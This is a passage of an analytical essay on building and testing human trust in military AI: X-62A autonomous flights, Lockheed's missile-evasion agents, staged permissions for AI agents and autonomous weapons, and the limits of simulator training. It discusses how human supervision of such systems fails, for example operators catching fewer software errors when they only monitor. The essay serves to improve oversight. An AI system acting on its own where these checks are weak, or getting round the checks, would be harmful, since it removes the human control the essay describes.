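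Slides from a conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, describe how researchers could measure whether a pilot's trust matches the software's reliability. They would estimate trust from the pilot's heart rate, sweat, eye movements, attention to other tasks and takeovers from the software, then compare it with the software's past performance in similar situations. A pilot who relaxed in situations where the software had performed poorly would be trusting it too much. Some of these signals are ambiguous, since a tight turn raises a pilot's heart rate whether or not they trust the software.

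*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by ACE, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention. Pilots did other combat tasks during live manoeuvres in which autonomous agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated. With the system, they did better at their tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. The increase in trust is an improvement only if the pilots still checked on the autonomy when they needed to.

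Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, learned about the X-62A more directly by flying in it on 3 May 2024. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, FlightGlobal reported. Like the French supervisor who jumped with a machine-packed parachute, Kendall showed others that he would risk his life on the machine, though unlike the supervisor, he had a safety pilot.

### What permits the next step

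Kendall, now out of office, still thinks trust has to accumulate. In July 2026 he discussed the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. He sees more simulation and more exercises as the next step (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The Air Force was preparing to try the aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*.

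Lockheed Martin has used the X-62A to develop AI that evades missiles, in a project called Have Remy. Aerospace America reports that the company built dozens of AI agents and that engineers ran them through simplified, randomised missile attacks. The software went from mass simulation to an F-16 simulator and then into the air. Lockheed claims that engineers could test an update within hours and send it to the aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). If so, a new version could arrive with a test record, though all of it would come from the simulator.

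In August 2026 Lockheed announced that AI aboard the X-62A had also flown 27 intercepts against a crewed jet (AIN, *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts*, 2026). Even if all 27 succeeded, they would rule out only failure rates above about one in ten.

The Air Force also plans to use AI agents for staff work. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, expects that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with them. Permissions are a natural way to field these agents in stages. An agent could first read intelligence reports, later draft orders for an officer to send, and only much later send routine orders itself.

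Some companies have a similar path in mind for weapons. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone weapons maker Epirus, described a system in which people start in the loop and end up outside it. Hiatt has a commercial interest, but many people without one would agree with that order.

The results that should allow each step are less clear. For flight tests, Javorsek proposed that testers fly a system whose behaviour they cannot predict only if they can set firm physical bounds on it. Otherwise, they have to redesign the test or the system. On the X-62A, a safety pilot who can disengage the AI provides much of that protection. An autonomous weapon in combat has no safety pilot, so its commander needs some other limit, such as a stretch of sea that it cannot leave.

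Staged fielding also needs a standard set before the results are in. A commander might require operators to authorise every shot until the software has correctly classified 3,000 friendly aircraft in a row. The commander could then allow supervisory control in one area, and withdraw it after a single serious error. Without such a rule, a unit under pressure can move to the next stage because the last one seemed to go well.

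Good results at one stage of fielding can mislead people about the next, because the operator's job changes. Suppose the software makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 recommendations, and operators who authorise each shot catch eight of them. When the same operators only monitor the system, they catch three. Seven errors now get through instead of two, even though the software hasn't changed. Testers therefore need to record what the software would have done by itself, and to test how well people supervise it in the new mode before relying on that supervision.

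### Rare emergencies and generated ones

Hawley objects that simulators rarely prepare people for the extreme situations in which intervention matters most. Instructors tend to script what they expect to happen, as the Army did with its Patriot drills before 2003.

Supporters of simulation can reply that AI could generate far more hard cases than any instructor could write. The Tornado shootdown involved at least three equipment problems at once. If a simulator's designers listed 20 such problems, software could turn each of the 1,140 possible combinations of three into an exercise. A crew that spent ten minutes on each would finish in 190 hours, or about five working weeks. Encountering all the same combinations in service could take longer than anyone's career.

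Simulation works only for problems that someone has thought to include. A simulator that leaves out radar interference could run a million trials without producing the false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown. Thirty sites using that simulator would all miss the same problem, so their combined results would look much more reassuring than they should.

Javorsek warned developers to expect mismatches between simulation and reality. Mezzacappa and colleagues dealt with some of them by copying errors from live exercises into their virtual battlefield, and Lockheed says it uses flight results to correct its simulations. Both methods are sensible, but they can only correct problems that someone has already encountered in the real world.

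Practising on so many hard cases can also lead people to overestimate how often the software fails. Suppose a well-trained operator rejects 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of right ones. In a simulator where one recommendation in ten is wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 80 correct rejections and 18 mistaken ones, an excellent score. If only one in 10,000 is wrong in service, the same operator would reject about 200 right recommendations for each error, and would still miss one error in five. Instructors can reduce this problem by telling crews the real error rate and teaching them to make a quick extra check before they reject a recommendation.

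Boredom is harder to simulate. A trainee in a simulator knows that something will probably go wrong within the hour, whereas a crew on a night shift has good reason to expect nothing to happen. Airport security services handle this by inserting fake images of weapons among X-rays of real luggage. Doing the same on a live air-defence console would be dangerous because the crew could fire a real missile at a false track.

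### Whether the training carries over

The best evidence that training in simulation carries over to the real world is about software rather than people. ACE's software learned to dogfight in simulation and then flew a real fighter without a safety pilot having to step in. This does not show that a crew who learned to supervise such software in a simulator would supervise it well in combat.

There is much less evidence about the crews. The Fort Carson soldiers trained in simulation and on the vehicles, and still did much of the work by hand, although faulty equipment may explain that. Hawley's more demanding training produced good results with a Patriot unit, but no war followed, so that unit could not be compared with others in combat. The F-16 pilots practised automatic recoveries in real aircraft, so their experience is stronger evidence for exercises than for simulators.

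Armed forces have long relied on exercises to replace some combat experience. The US Air Force founded its Red Flag exercise in 1975 to give pilots something like their first ten combat missions, because those who survived ten had a much better chance of surviving the rest. However, Red Flag mainly teaches pilots to fight a human enemy, which is a different skill from recognising when their own software is wrong.

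The Army could check this using data from the recent fighting with Iran. It presumably has its air-defence crews' training records and recordings of many of the tracks they saw, so it could compare how crews with different amounts of practice on hard cases handled ambiguous tracks. The crews would not have been assigned to their training at random, but the comparison would still be better evidence than another survey of their confidence.

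Commanders need practice as well, since they choose the operating mode. A senior Air Force official said on 30 November that AI would transform the service's wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). A wargame could let commanders set the rules for an autonomous weapon and see the results, and might have quickly shown that bringing a Patriot launcher to "ready" could fire it. But the game's designers also decide how reliable the simulated weapon is. If they copy the manufacturer's figures, commanders could become very confident in a weapon that nobody has properly tested.
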